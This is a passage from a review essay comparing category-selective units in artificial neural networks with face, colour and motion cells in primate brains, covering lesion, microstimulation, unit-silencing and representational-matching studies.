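Random weights can favour faces because photographs of faces share a layout. In a centred portrait, the eyes are usually dark and the cheeks light. If a filter's weights at those four places are positive or negative at random, one filter in 16 will be negative at both eyes and positive at both cheeks, and will respond strongly to most portraits. Later layers combine many of these chance matches. The units should therefore favour any class of pictures with a consistent layout, and they do. Of the untrained units that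 the team studied in detail, 465 preferred faces, 772 horns, 107 flowers, 63 chairs and 7 hands. Only 39 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories had selective units, and categories whose pictures produced similar patterns of activity tended to have more of them.

How the units were chosen may also explain why, like many face cells, they responded less to inverted faces. A unit picked because its random weights happen to fit upright faces will usually fit inverted faces less well.

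The team then trained networks on three collections of pictures and counted the face units again.

| Training | Face-selective units in ten networks | Selectivity compared with untrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,267 | |
| ImageNet, with recognisable faces removed | 2,452 | Lower |
| Ordinary ImageNet | 3,561 | Lower |
| ImageNet with faces added | 3,585 | Higher |

Training reduced the number of face units in every case, and made them more selective only when Baek and colleagues added faces to the training images. The team also used these faces elsewhere in the study, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with particular pictures. The team suggests that training with faces strengthens the units that already prefer faces and removes the weaker ones. They think the brain may also start with a rough preference that experience refines.

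When Prince and colleagues repeated the test on an untrained AlexNet, only 14.6 per cent of the units in the first fully connected layer preferred faces, bodies, scenes or words, less than half the share in the trained network. These units' preferences were also weaker and did not carry over to a second set of pictures. Baek's team had mostly changed the faces, whereas Prince's second set also had new objects, so a unit that preferred faces to a few particular objects could pass Baek's test and fail Prince's.

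An untrained network is an essential control, because the face units in a trained network may have little to do with training. Le and colleagues included this control in their search for a face detector.

### How much experience with faces is enough

Researchers can vary the number of faces used to train a network. In *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026) trained 1,224 networks on between 2 and 1,000 people, all White adults, with 1 to 300 photographs of each. They then tested the networks on whether two new photographs showed the same person.

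People recognise upright faces better than inverted ones, and faces of their own race and age group better than others. The networks showed similar advantages, but only after enough training. They were scored on the chance that two photographs of the same person would be rated more alike than two photographs of different people, so guessing would give 0.5. The difference in score between upright and inverted faces grew from 0.001 with fewer than ten training photographs to 0.18 with tens of thousands, and the advantage for White over Asian faces grew from 0.016 to 0.175. Most of the change came from improvement on upright White faces, which matches what happens as children grow up.

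Psychologists have often taken the inversion effect as a sign of special, perhaps innate, machinery for faces. These networks showed the effect without such machinery, so the effect alone is not good evidence for it. Guy and colleagues do not claim that experience is the only cause in people. They measured how well whole networks recognised faces and did not examine single units, so the experiment can't show whether the units became more selective as the networks improved.

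### Colour in one half of AlexNet

The first known case of units in a deep image network separating by colour was an unintended result of splitting the network between two graphics cards. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton split AlexNet this way in 2012 because one card did not have enough memory. Each card held 48 of the 96 filters in the first layer, and the two halves exchanged information only at the third layer and in the fully connected layers.

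After training, the filters on one card responded mostly to edges and stripes at various angles, largely regardless of colour, while those on the other responded mostly to patches of colour. The designers saw this division every time they trained the network, whatever its starting weights, although the colour filters were not always on the same card.

The missing connections between the cards probably explain why the colour filters gathered on one of them. A second-layer unit could combine only first-layer filters on its own card, so a unit that needed to compare several colours worked best if all the colour filters were on that card. Once one card had slightly more of them, another colour filter would have been more useful there than on the other card. In 2021 Chelsea Voss and colleagues reported similar sorting in other image networks with separate branches, and suggested that branches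 bring out groupings that also exist, less visibly, in networks without them.

Other image networks usually have colour and colour-agnostic filters mixed together in their first layer. The task and the pictures are enough to produce colour filters, but the split between AlexNet's two graphics cards was needed to gather them in one place. The half of AlexNet with the colour filters is therefore more like a cortical area with many colour cells than a single colour cell.

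### Motion needs video

AlexNet has no units for motion, and could not have any. It sees one still picture at a time, and a single frame of a bar moving left can be identical to a frame of the same bar moving right. A unit that detects direction has to compare at least two moments. For instance, let a be 1 when the bar is at one point and b be 1 when it is at the next point to the right, and give the unit the output

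y = f(a one moment ago + b now − 1)

where f turns negative values into zero. If the bar moves right, from the first point to the second, y is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If it moves left or stays at either point, y is 0.

In 2021 Shahab Bakhtiari and colleagues trained a network with two parallel pathways to predict what would come next in videos, without using labels. One pathway became better at recognising objects and the other at judging which way dots were moving. The pathways also resembled two sets of areas in the mouse's visual cortex, one that researchers associate with recognition and one that they associate with movement.

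Bakhtiari's team gave their network two pathways, just as AlexNet's designers gave theirs two halves, but didn't tell either pathway which job to do. Zeki's comparison of V4 and V5 in the monkey raised the question of why colour and motion have separate areas. These networks suggest that training can assign different work to separate pathways, but they don't explain why a brain would grow separate pathways.

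### Experts that look like specialists

Mixture-of-experts networks take this division further, using several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each picture to a few of them. Researchers usually infer what an expert does from the pictures it receives. Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026), in *Beyond Routing*, tested whether this inference is reliable. They trained networks with 4, 8 or 16 experts on unlabelled photographs, with two experts handling each picture. A penalty discouraged the router from relying on only a few experts.

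The experts looked like specialists in animals or vehicles when judged by the router's choices. The team then bypassed the router, showed every picture to every expert and measured the size of each response. One expert that had seemed to specialise in deer responded most strongly to grainy textures, which the deer photographs happened to share. In a network with four experts, the 66 dimensions that Contier and colleagues used to describe objects explained 42 to 54 per cent of the variation in the router's scores, but only 13 to 20 per cent of the variation in the experts' responses. The experts also distinguished categories about equally well, although they responded most strongly to different things.

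Across ten networks of each size, trained from different starting weights, the experts reliably fell into two groups, one that responded most to living things and irregular textures and another that responded most to manufactured things and regular shapes. IT cortex has a similar division. But an expert contains many units, so its preference, like a voxel's, doesn't show what any single unit prefers. The penalty on uneven use also forced the experts to share the work, so training determined only how they divided it. The networks were small, and large commercial ones may divide the work differently.

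### Why ordinary networks have no patches

None of the training described so far would produce a face patch. The order of units in a fully connected layer is arbitrary, so nothing in training favours placing similar units side by side. A convolutional layer has a spatial layout, but it follows that of the picture, and every channel is present at every position.

To get patches, researchers have to give the units positions and make those positions matter. In 2024 Eshed Margalit and colleagues did this by placing each layer's units on an imaginary sheet of cortex. Zhou, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *TDSNNs*, who adapted the method to networks whose units send spikes, give the penalty as

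L = ½ (1 − corr(r, d))

For every pair of units in a sample, r is the correlation between their responses and d is the inverse of the distance between them. The penalty is 0 when r rises and falls exactly in step with d, and 1 when it does the opposite. Training reduces this penalty and task errors together.

Suppose three units sit on a line at positions 0, 1 and 3, and two of them respond alike, with a correlation of 0.8. The other two pairs have correlations of 0.2 and 0.1. The penalty can be as low as 0.003 if the similar units are at 0 and 1, and as high as 0.89 if they are at 0 and 3. The positions stay fixed during training, so the network can reduce the penalty only by changing what its units respond to.

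In Margalit's networks, this produced smooth maps of edge angle in an early layer, like those in V1, and patches for categories such as faces and places in a late layer. The spiking networks developed similar maps and patches, but clustering was much weaker when they were trained without the penalty. Topographic networks often lose accuracy in forming these patches. Zhou and colleagues cite a loss of 3 per cent on ImageNet for the best earlier network and report none for their own.

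Because the penalty directly rewards nearby units for responding alike, some clustering was bound to appear. The more informative result is that the clusters corresponded to categories like those in the brain, which nobody had specified. A penalty on long connections is a fairer test of why patches form, since it doesn't directly reward similarity. In 2022 Nicholas Blauch, Marlene Behrmann and David Plaut trained networks with such a penalty, and clusters for faces, objects and scenes also appeared. The need to keep connections short could plausibly explain why a brain has patches, because nerve fibres take up space and use energy. An ordinary network is trained without any penalty on distance, so it can have as many face units as a topographic one without grouping them into a patch.

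## Removing or driving selective cells and units

Training can produce units that respond more strongly to faces than to other things, but this does not show that the network uses them to recognise faces. The same is true of cells in a brain. A cell can respond selectively simply because of the signals it receives, and its own signals may not affect what the animal sees or does.

*Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015), a review of experiments that stimulate the visual cortex, gives an example from depth vision. The two eyes see slightly different images, and the offset between them is a cue to depth. Some cells are tuned to this offset even when the contrast in one eye's image is reversed, so that light dots in one image match dark dots in the other, but people see no coherent depth in such images.

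To find out whether a group of cells affects behaviour, researchers have to change its activity. Silencing or destroying the group tests whether it is necessary. Driving it tests whether its activity is sufficient to change a judgement, for instance to make a monkey report a face that is not there. This is sufficiency in a limited sense, because the rest of the brain still has to work.

Suppose ten units each output 1 for a face, and a later unit detects a face when their total is at least 5. Silencing any one of the ten leaves a total of 9, so the network still detects the face. Silencing six leaves 4, and the network misses it. Driving five units to output 1 when there is no face makes the network detect a face anyway. An experimenter who silenced the units only one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

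### Losing motion, colour and faces

*The contribution of LM to the neuroscience of movement vision* (Zihl and Heywood, 2015) describes the best-known case of selective loss, a woman known as LM. In 1978, blood clots in the veins of her brain damaged both hemispheres, and she could no longer see things move. People and cars were "suddenly here and then there", and tea looked frozen as she poured it. She could still see colours and shapes normally, judge distances and recognise faces. In tests, however, she judged the movement of a target fairly accurately up to about 6 degrees of visual angle per second, but not above that. Her motion vision was essentially unchanged eight years after the first report.

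LM's case is strong evidence that a person can lose motion vision without losing the rest of their sight. It is weaker evidence about the motion area V5, or MT, because, as Zeki points out, LM's damage extended well beyond it. The review *Akinetopsia* adds that damage to one hemisphere may be enough to cause akinetopsia, or motion blindness, but it also cites researchers who think such cases are milder or affect only the half of the visual field opposite the damage.

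Experiments on monkeys can be more precise. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) summarises a series in which monkeys watched flickering dots. Some of the dots move together in one direction while the rest appear at random places, and the monkey reports the direction by looking at one of two lights. Its threshold is the percentage of dots that must move together for the monkey to be right 82 per cent of the time.

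The team injected a toxin that destroyed 2 to 3 square millimetres of MT in one hemisphere. The next day, thresholds in the opposite half of the visual field were three to eight times as high as before. Thresholds in the other half had not changed, so tiredness or inattention alone could not explain the rise. The contrast the monkey needed to judge the angle of a stationary grating had not changed either.

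With daily practice, the monkey recovered completely within a week. Another monkey, which lost all of MT in one hemisphere, recovered only partly. MT is therefore necessary for normal performance on this task, but other pathways can partly compensate for its loss.

People can also lose colour vision through brain damage, and then describe the world as grey. According to *Assessing higher-order visual functions*, almost every documented case involves damage on both sides of the brain, to the lingual gyrus and the back of the fusiform gyrus, where the 1991 PET scans had shown a response to colour. These patients often see brightness normally.

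But the damage seldom affects only one function. *Cerebral trauma-induced dyschromatopsia in the left hemifield* cites a survey of 83 people who had lost some or all of their colour vision. Gaps in the visual field were also present in 88 per cent, and 72 per cent had prosopagnosia, the inability to recognise familiar faces. The colour and face areas both lie on the fusiform gyrus, so a single stroke can easily damage both. Such cases show that the region matters for colour and faces, but not that either function depends on cells that serve only that function.

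*A causal relationship between face-patch activity and face-detection behavior* reports an experiment in which researchers silenced one of the 12 face patches in a monkey's two hemispheres by injecting muscimol, a drug that temporarily stops neurons from firing. The monkeys became worse at finding faces, even though they could move their eyes freely and the other 11 patches still worked. They also had to find other kinds of object, which let the researchers check that the impairment was specific to faces.

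### Shifting judgements of motion

An area can be necessary without supplying the relevant information. MT, for example, might only provide a steady input that another area needs to work. Newsome and colleagues therefore checked how well they could infer the direction of the dots from the cells' responses.

They recorded from 60 MT neurons in two monkeys during the task. For each neuron, they imagined a second neuron that preferred the opposite direction, and calculated how often an observer would be right by trusting whichever of the two fired more. One neuron had a threshold of 4.4 per cent of dots, while the monkey's threshold on the same trials was 6.1 per cent. Of the neurons recorded, 76 per cent had thresholds within a factor of two of the monkey's. Single cells therefore carried the information, but recordings could not show that the monkey used it.

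Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome tested this in 1990 by driving the cells with electric current. In MT, cells that prefer the same direction lie together in columns. The team placed an electrode where the preferred direction stayed constant for at least 150 micrometres, and matched the position, direction and speed of the dots to the preferences of the cells there. On a random half of the trials, they applied 10-microampere pulses, 200 per second, for as long as the dots were visible. They rewarded the monkey only for reporting the dots' true direction.

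A curve of the following kind describes the effect:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx + cI))

Here P is the probability that the monkey chooses the cells' preferred direction, and x is the percentage of dots moving together, negative when they move the opposite way. I is 1 when the current is on and 0 when it is off. The constants a, b and c come from fitting the curve to the monkey's choices. The current has the same effect as adding c/b per cent of dots moving in the preferred direction.

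This shift was 7.7 per cent of dots in one experiment and 20.1 per cent in another. If a were 0 and b were 0.1, for example, then with purely random dots a shift of 7.7 per cent would raise the share of choices for the preferred direction from 50 to 68 per cent, and a shift of 20.1 per cent would raise it to 88 per cent.

The team stimulated 62 sites in three monkeys and found a significant effect at 30. At 29 of these, the shift was towards the cells' preferred direction. At the 5 per cent threshold, chance would produce about three significant effects, split between the two directions.

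Several results suggest that the current changed a signal about motion rather than simply pushing the eyes one way. The preferred direction varied across sites, and so did the eye movements used to report it. At two sites only 250 micrometres apart, where the cells preferred opposite directions, the current shifted choices in opposite directions. When the dots appeared outside the cells' receptive field, the current had little or no effect.

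The current still drove many cells at once. Earlier measurements suggested that it directly activated neurons within about 85 micrometres of the electrode tip. If a cubic millimetre of cortex holds 100,000 neurons, a sphere of that radius contains about 260. Cicmil and Krug report that raising the current to 80 microamperes abolished the bias and made the monkeys worse at the task, probably because the stronger current reached cells with other preferences.

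Besides its causal role in motion vision, MT contributes to some judgements of depth. Many of its cells are tuned to depth as well as motion. Stimulating them shifted monkeys' judgements in a task with large differences in depth but not in one with fine differences, although some of the cells were sensitive enough for the fine task. In the neighbouring area MST, cells respond both to the visual effects of the animal's own movement and to signals from its organs of balance. Cicmil and Krug describe an experiment in which stimulating MST changed monkeys' judgements of their heading when they relied on sight but not when they relied on balance. Stimulation may have had no effect on the balance judgements because tuning to balance was generally weak at those sites.

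### Shifting judgements towards faces

Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006), in *Microstimulation of inferotemporal cortex influences face categorization*, applied the same method to face cells. Two monkeys saw pictures partly hidden by visual noise for 54 milliseconds each, and looked left for a face or right for anything else. The non-face pictures included bodies seen from behind, and the faces included masks and sculptures, so the monkeys could not succeed by separating living things from objects.

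The team measured d′ for small clusters of cells and called a site face-selective if d′ was above 1, a much stricter threshold than the 0.2 that Shi and colleagues used for single cells. They then stimulated 31 face-selective sites and 55 others at 50 microamperes for 50 milliseconds.

The current significantly shifted choices towards faces at 19 of the 31 face-selective sites and at only one of the 55 other sites, where d′ was 0.94, just below the cut-off for face selectivity. It never significantly shifted choices away from faces. The monkeys earned less juice at sites where the shift was larger, so they were not choosing "face" to get more of it.

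The size of the effect depended on when the current arrived. Between 50 and 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared, when the first visual signals reach IT cortex, the correlation between a site's d′ and the shift was 0.64. Between 100 and 150 milliseconds it was 0.54. In the first 50 milliseconds, before the cells normally respond, it was 0.15 and not significant. The effect was larger when neighbouring sites preferred faces too.

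This is good evidence that face-cell clusters contribute to deciding whether something is a face. It is less clear what the monkeys saw, because they had only two possible answers. A monkey that saw something odd but not quite a face might still have chosen "face".

In 2017 Sebastian Moeller and colleagues reported that stimulating face patches changed how monkeys perceived faces and some other objects, including apples and cartoon houses. According to the study's abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Altered Perceptions*, some of the affected objects did not activate the stimulated patch. Kumar, Mergan and Vogels (2022), in *It is not just the category*, stimulated body patches in macaques while the animals sorted pictures into categories, and concluded that the effects depend on several interacting factors as well as the category that most activates a patch.

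### Illusory faces and colours in people

People can describe what they see during stimulation. In 2017 Gerwin Schalk and colleagues reported on a 26-year-old man with epilepsy who had 188 electrodes on the surface of his brain. He saw illusory faces on top of whatever he was looking at when they stimulated a region that responded more strongly to faces, and rainbows when they stimulated sites that responded more strongly to colour.

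Cicmil and Krug describe another patient, who saw blue-purple when researchers stimulated a site in a colour area. The same electrode later recorded its largest response to blue-purple. This match is more specific than a general link between the area and colour, but it comes from one site in one person.

Other stimulation studies have been less successful. In one, stimulation at about two thirds of the face-selective sites produced face-related hallucinations or briefly stopped patients from naming familiar faces. In another, stimulating the fusiform face area produced either nothing or a simple spot of light. *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* reports on 52 sites in the fusiform region, 24 of them face-selective. Patients said that a real face in front of them became distorted when researchers stimulated some of the face-selective sites, but not when the researchers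 only pretended to switch on the current. They call these reports anecdotal because time at the bedside was too short for a controlled experiment.

Electrodes on the surface of the brain are also much less precise than the ones used in monkeys. The study that found hallucinations or naming failures at two thirds of its face-selective sites used 2 to 10 milliamperes, at least 200 times the current in the MT experiment. The illusions link regions to experiences of faces and colour, but they reveal very little about individual cells.

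### Silencing single units in networks

In an artificial network, an experimenter can silence exactly one unit by setting its output to zero. In 2018 Ari Morcos and colleagues did this in image classifiers and found that silencing class-selective units harmed performance no more than silencing others. They also found that networks with more selective units classified new pictures no better, and sometimes worse.

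Bolei Zhou and colleagues replied the same year that overall accuracy does not reveal the damage. When they silenced a selective unit, accuracy fell for particular classes, though not always for the class to which the unit responded most strongly, and sometimes rose for others. If a network has 1,000 equally common classes and silencing a unit lowers accuracy on one of them from 80 to 30 per cent, overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points. A one-point gain in each of 50 other classes would offset that fall.

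Results for language were also mixed. In 2019 one team found that silencing units selective for linguistic features harmed performance more than silencing less selective ones. Another team silenced a well-known unit that tracks whether a product review is positive or negative, and found no clear effect.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argued that silencing single units could not establish whether networks need selective units. Other units may carry the same information, as in the example of the ten face units. Removing a unit from a trained network also shows only how a network that learned to use that unit performs without it, not whether it needed to learn a selective unit at all.

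They therefore changed selectivity during training by adding a term to the quantity that training reduces:

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity index

The index is the version Morcos and colleagues used in 2018. Training makes units more selective when α is positive and less selective when it is negative. The term did not apply to the output layer, whose units have to be selective. For each setting, the team trained 20 networks from different starting weights.

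| Network and pictures | Change in average selectivity | Change in accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | Reduced | Up by more than 2% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | Divided by about 2.5 | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | Divided by about 20, to nearly zero | Down by about 2% |
| All networks tested | Increased | Down significantly |

Even small increases in selectivity did harm. The team also checked whether selectivity had merely shifted from single units to mixtures of units, as it would if the axes were rotated, but even the most selective mixtures they could find had become less selective.

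This result calls for caution because a unit with a low selectivity index can still separate classes perfectly if its outputs differ between classes by a small but reliable amount. The networks could have learned to use such differences. The team found that selectivity also fell on a different measure, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation.

The experiment is good evidence that image networks can classify well with very little class selectivity in their hidden units. But an ordinary network may still depend on the selective units it has, even if it could have learned to classify without them.

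### Silencing and driving groups of units

More recent studies select whole groups of units with the tests neuroscientists use to find areas in brain scans. In 2025 Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues tested language models with a method for finding the brain's language areas, which compares responses to sentences with responses to lists of made-up words. Silencing the units most selective for sentences severely impaired the models on language tasks, while silencing the same number of randomly chosen units did far less harm.

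AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) later extended this approach to vision in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*. They took a trained model that handles pictures, sound and text, and trained it further with a spatial penalty like the one in Margalit's networks. The resulting model, Topo-Omni, developed clusters that responded most strongly to faces, bodies, scenes or objects.

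Suppressing the 10 per cent of units in the vision part of the model that most preferred faces reduced its ability to identify faces almost to zero. It still recognised bodies, scenes and objects nearly as well as before. Suppressing the units for those other categories barely affected its identification of faces. Driving the activity of 15 per cent of the face units in the direction associated with faces made the model report a face for almost every picture. Driving the units for bodies, scenes or objects had much weaker effects.

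The face cluster had a d′ of 0.36, far below the cut-off of 1 for the sites in Afraz's experiment, although the two values may not be strictly comparable. If the cluster's units are as weakly selective as this suggests, none of them is close to being a face detector, yet the model can't identify faces without the cluster.

Clusters do make such experiments easier to compare with brain stimulation, as the team argues, but a group of units can be necessary for a task without being clustered. Dobs and colleagues found separate sets of filters for faces and objects in an ordinary network, which had no map of its units, and the language models of 2025 had no map either.

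### Using a network to plan stimulation of a brain

If a network with a cortical map resembles IT cortex closely enough, it should predict what happens when a current reaches a particular place. Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, tested this in two macaques with grids of electrodes in IT cortex. They showed the same pictures to the monkeys and to several networks, and found the position on a network's map where the responses best matched those at the 64 electrodes of a grid. They then simulated a current at each candidate site. The change in a unit's activity at distance d from the electrode was

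Δr = min(r₀ + γf, 200) × e^(−d/L)

Here r₀ is the resting rate of 30 spikes per second, f is the number of pulses per second, and γ sets how much each pulse adds. L is a distance that grows with the current. A unit at distance L receives 37 per cent of the effect at the electrode tip, and one at twice that distance receives 14 per cent. The model therefore includes the spread that makes real stimulation imprecise.

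For each site, the team generated a series of seven pictures that changed gradually in a way that should raise the activity of the cells there. The monkeys had to choose which end of the series a picture resembled more, with or without the current. In the first experiment, the correlation between the predicted and actual shifts in their choices was 0.58 for one monkey and 0.53 for the other, but the average shift was not significantly above zero. The second experiment used only one monkey because the signals from the other's electrodes had deteriorated. The average shift was significant (p = 0.043), but the correlation was only 0.09.

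Neither experiment showed both that the stimulation worked and that the network could predict where it would work best. Mehrer and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they did not have time to test randomly chosen sites and pictures for comparison. The result is promising, but the data do not yet support everything the title claims.

The team also used an image generator to show how simulated stimulation changed the network's activity. Driving a face-selective site turned a cat's tail into a second face and enlarged a bear's face. These images resemble the faces that Schalk's patient saw, but an image generated from a network's activity is not a report of an experience.

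### One unit or a whole group

Results from brains and networks agree best for groups of cells or units. In both monkeys and Topo-Omni, silencing a group that prefers faces harms face recognition more than other abilities, and driving such a group makes "face" a more likely answer. In both, the effect grows with the size of the group. The evidence about single cells or units comes almost entirely from networks, where silencing one unit usually does little overall harm. None of the brain experiments here silenced or drove one cell alone.

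Newsome's monkey relearned the motion task within a week of losing part of MT, but a network's weights stay fixed unless someone trains it again. A network tested straight after the damage may therefore seem to depend permanently on units it could learn to do without. The closest comparison is with the monkey's test on the day after the injection, when its deficit was greatest.

The brain experiments also worked only where similar cells lie together. A current reaches every cell near the electrode, so it can drive a column of motion cells or a cluster of face cells, but it can't single out a few face cells scattered among hundreds of others. Desimone's survey found three such scattered face cells, far apart. Selective units in an ordinary network layer are also scattered, but an experimenter can silence each one individually.

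## Matching individual network units with individual neurons

Silencing a selective unit can show what it does in its own network, but not whether it resembles any neuron. To test that, researchers show the same pictures to a network and a brain and compare the responses. Most of these studies compare whole layers with whole brain areas.

### Predicting the brain with a weighted sum

The commonest method is linear prediction. For each neuron or voxel, researchers find the weights that best predict its response from the outputs x₁ to xₙ of a layer's units:

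predicted response = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Researchers fit the weights on some of the pictures, predict the responses to the rest, and report how well the predictions correlate with the measurements.

A layer often has more units than the experiment has pictures. Many sets of weights then perfectly fit a neuron's responses to the pictures used to set them, but predict its responses to other pictures badly. Ridge regression, a common remedy, keeps the weights small by penalising the sum of their squares. Rotating the axes of the activity space changes neither this penalty nor the best weighted sum, so a layer of specialised units and a layer of random mixtures of them get exactly the same score.

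Linear prediction is also a lenient test of whole networks. In *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks*, Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025) point out that networks trained on a single task predict the entire human visual system surprisingly well. Yet its three main pathways serve different purposes, and they found clear differences in what the pathways' main components respond to.

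Part of the explanation may be that the scores depend on a few properties that almost every network learns. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, compared hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different designs, tasks and training images. Reducing each network to fewer than 10 of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to human brain scans. If so few dimensions are enough for a good score, the score can reveal very little about a network's individual units.

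### Comparing patterns of similarity

Gupta and Dobs used representational similarity analysis to study illusory faces. The method measures how much a network's responses differ between each pair of pictures, and correlates these differences, called distances, with the brain's. A set of 96 pictures gives 96 × 95 / 2 = 4,560 distances for each system.

The method doesn't require fitting weights or pairing units with neurons. But rotation leaves Euclidean distances unchanged, so this score can't distinguish specialised units from mixed ones either.

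A high score doesn't show that the two systems respond to the same features, because one could respond only to colour and the other only to shape.

| Picture | Colour system | Shape system |
|---|---|---|
| Red ball | 1 | 1 |
| Grey brick | 0 | 0 |
| Red brick | 1 | 0 |
| Grey ball | 0 | 1 |

If an experimenter shows only red balls and grey bricks, the two systems respond identically and their distances correlate perfectly. With one picture of each of the four combinations of colour and shape, the correlation is −0.5, although neither system has changed. The results differ because colour and shape always went together in the first set of pictures. Many properties of everyday photographs also go together, though less strictly. Linear prediction has the same weakness, because a colour unit would predict a shape cell perfectly in the first set.

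Two systems can also share some features and differ in the rest. According to *Representation biases* (2025), networks tend to represent easy features more strongly than difficult ones, so a high score may reflect agreement on the easy features alone. The same could be true of a comparison between two people's brains.

### One partner for each unit

A stricter method pairs each unit with a single partner. For two networks of the same size, researchers calculate the correlation between every unit in one and every unit in the other, then find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average correlation. Suppose the correlations are as follows.

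| | Unit y₁ | Unit y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Unit x₁ | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Unit x₂ | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Pairing x₁ with y₁ uses the highest correlation but leaves x₂ with y₂, so the average is (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5. Pairing x₁ with y₂ and x₂ with y₁ gives the higher average, (0.8 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.75, which is the score. Reordering the units doesn't change the score, but a rotation that mixes them usually does.

Units can't all be paired one-to-one when the networks differ in size. Each unit can instead be matched to the most similar unit in the other network, even if several units share a match, but large networks then look similar to everything. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) illustrates this with three small networks. X and Y have three units each, and no unit in X resembles any unit in Y. Z has six units, one copy of each unit in X and Y. When matches can be shared, X and Y both match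 Z perfectly, although they don't match each other at all.

Their solution is to let each unit divide its match among several partners, within limits. The soft matching score is

s = max Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ

Here rᵢⱼ is the correlation between unit i of the first network and unit j of the second, and Pᵢⱼ is the share of the match given to that pair. If the networks have N and M units, the shares must be non-negative and add up to 1/N for each unit in the first network and 1/M for each unit in the second. The maximum is over all sets of shares that meet these conditions.

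In the example, each unit in X has a share of 1/3, but each unit in Z has room for only 1/6. Half of an X unit's share can therefore go to its copy in Z, and the other half must go to units that it doesn't resemble. The total is 3 × 1/6 × 1 = 0.5, so X and Z count as half alike. For networks of equal size, the score equals the one-to-one average.

### Do the same units appear in different networks?

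Khosla and Williams used the score to test whether separately trained networks develop similar units or only similar activity spaces with arbitrary axes. They gradually rotated the axes of one layer's responses from their original position to a random one, and measured at each step how well the layer matched a layer in another network. The score fell steadily as the rotation increased, whereas it should have stayed about the same if the units were arbitrary.

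This happened in early and late layers of convolutional networks that differed only in their random starting weights. It also happened between two architectures, ResNet20 and VGG16, and between networks trained on two collections of small photographs. Bau's rotation experiment showed that single units match nameable concepts better than random directions do. The soft matching test doesn't rely on nameable concepts, so it can also detect agreement between units whose responses nobody can describe.

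The team then compared units in four image classifiers with voxels, rather than individual neurons, in brain scans of four people who had each seen the same 1,000 photographs three times. Linear prediction scores barely differed between the classifiers or between the three visual pathways. By the soft matching score, all four networks resembled the object-recognition pathway more than the other two, as expected from their training, and convolutional networks matched it better than Transformers did. Noise alone is unlikely to explain the difference between pathways, because noisier scans of the other two would probably have lowered the linear prediction scores as well.

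### Agreement between people, networks and brains

An axis of the whole activity space (as opposed to the preferred axis of one cell) is privileged if it lines up with a single unit and recurs across networks or brains. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for privileged axes in several kinds of brain data and in convolutional networks trained on natural images or sounds. The work first circulated in 2024 and appeared in a journal in 2026.

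The axes matched across individuals, across networks with different architectures and training goals, and between brain systems and networks trained on the same sense. The networks had no access to the meanings people attach to faces or food, so those meanings can't be the only reason for the match. The team also found that the original axes need fewer active units and less wiring to the next stage than rotated ones.

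De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, extended the test to 12 language models. Besides rotating the axes at random, they set an upper limit by searching for the rotation that gave the best possible match. Axes that match no better than random ones are arbitrary, and the team calls axes fully canonical if they match as well as the best rotation.

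Results for language models fell in between. Matching each unit in one model with its best counterpart in another gave an average correlation on new sentences of 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with random ones. The original axes gave higher correlations than random axes in all 12 comparisons, but the best rotation gave much higher correlations than either. The original axes' advantage over random ones was close to zero before training and grew as training progressed.

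The team also compared the models with brain scans of people reading. The average correlation between a voxel and its best-matching unit fell from 0.065 to 0.054 after rotation in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. De Varda and colleagues report that the original axes come much closer to the best possible match in sensory cortex and convolutional networks, so these small differences may understate the agreement in vision.

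Even so, "more than chance" can be a weak claim. A correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation in a unit's responses, and one of 0.25 for about 6 per cent. A difference of this size can be real and appear in every model while most of each unit's behaviour is specific to its own network.

Agreement also does not imply specialisation. Suppose two networks each contained the mixed units u and v from the earlier rotation example, which both respond to faces and to red things. The units would match perfectly across the networks, and any rotation that mixed them would lower the score, but neither unit would be specialised. De Varda and colleagues similarly distinguish axes that recur from axes that correspond to an interpretable feature, and they found some evidence of both in language models.

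Brain scans are also limited as evidence about single neurons, because a random rotation mixes voxels from all over an area, including those in separate patches for faces and scenes. If everyone has such patches, the original voxels will match between people better than the mixtures do, whatever the single neurons inside the patches are like.

Other studies of people have found more agreement in the activity space as a whole than in its parts. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that people share many dimensions, but that only about the first ten occupy the same places in different brains. The rest appeared only after a separate rotation for each person. This doesn't directly contradict the matching studies, because a matching score would still pair similar voxels that were in different places in two people's brains. The researchers add that better anatomical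 alignment might reveal more shared locations.

*Invariant inter subject relational structures in high order human visual cortex* recorded from 244 electrode sites in the higher visual areas of 19 patients. The most consistent property across patients was the distances between the patterns of activity for different pictures. Those distances would be the same whichever axes the brain used. The result is therefore compatible with the matching studies, which found only that the axes are somewhat consistent.

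### Face cells and the units of a β-VAE

The closest comparison between single units and single neurons comes from *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal neurons* (Higgins, Chang and colleagues, 2021). The study used 159 neurons in the face patch AM and 2,100 photographs of faces as stimuli.

The network was a β-VAE, which learns without labels. One half of it compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, each the output of a "latent unit", and the other half rebuilds the picture from the list. Training reduces

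loss = reconstruction error + β × penalty

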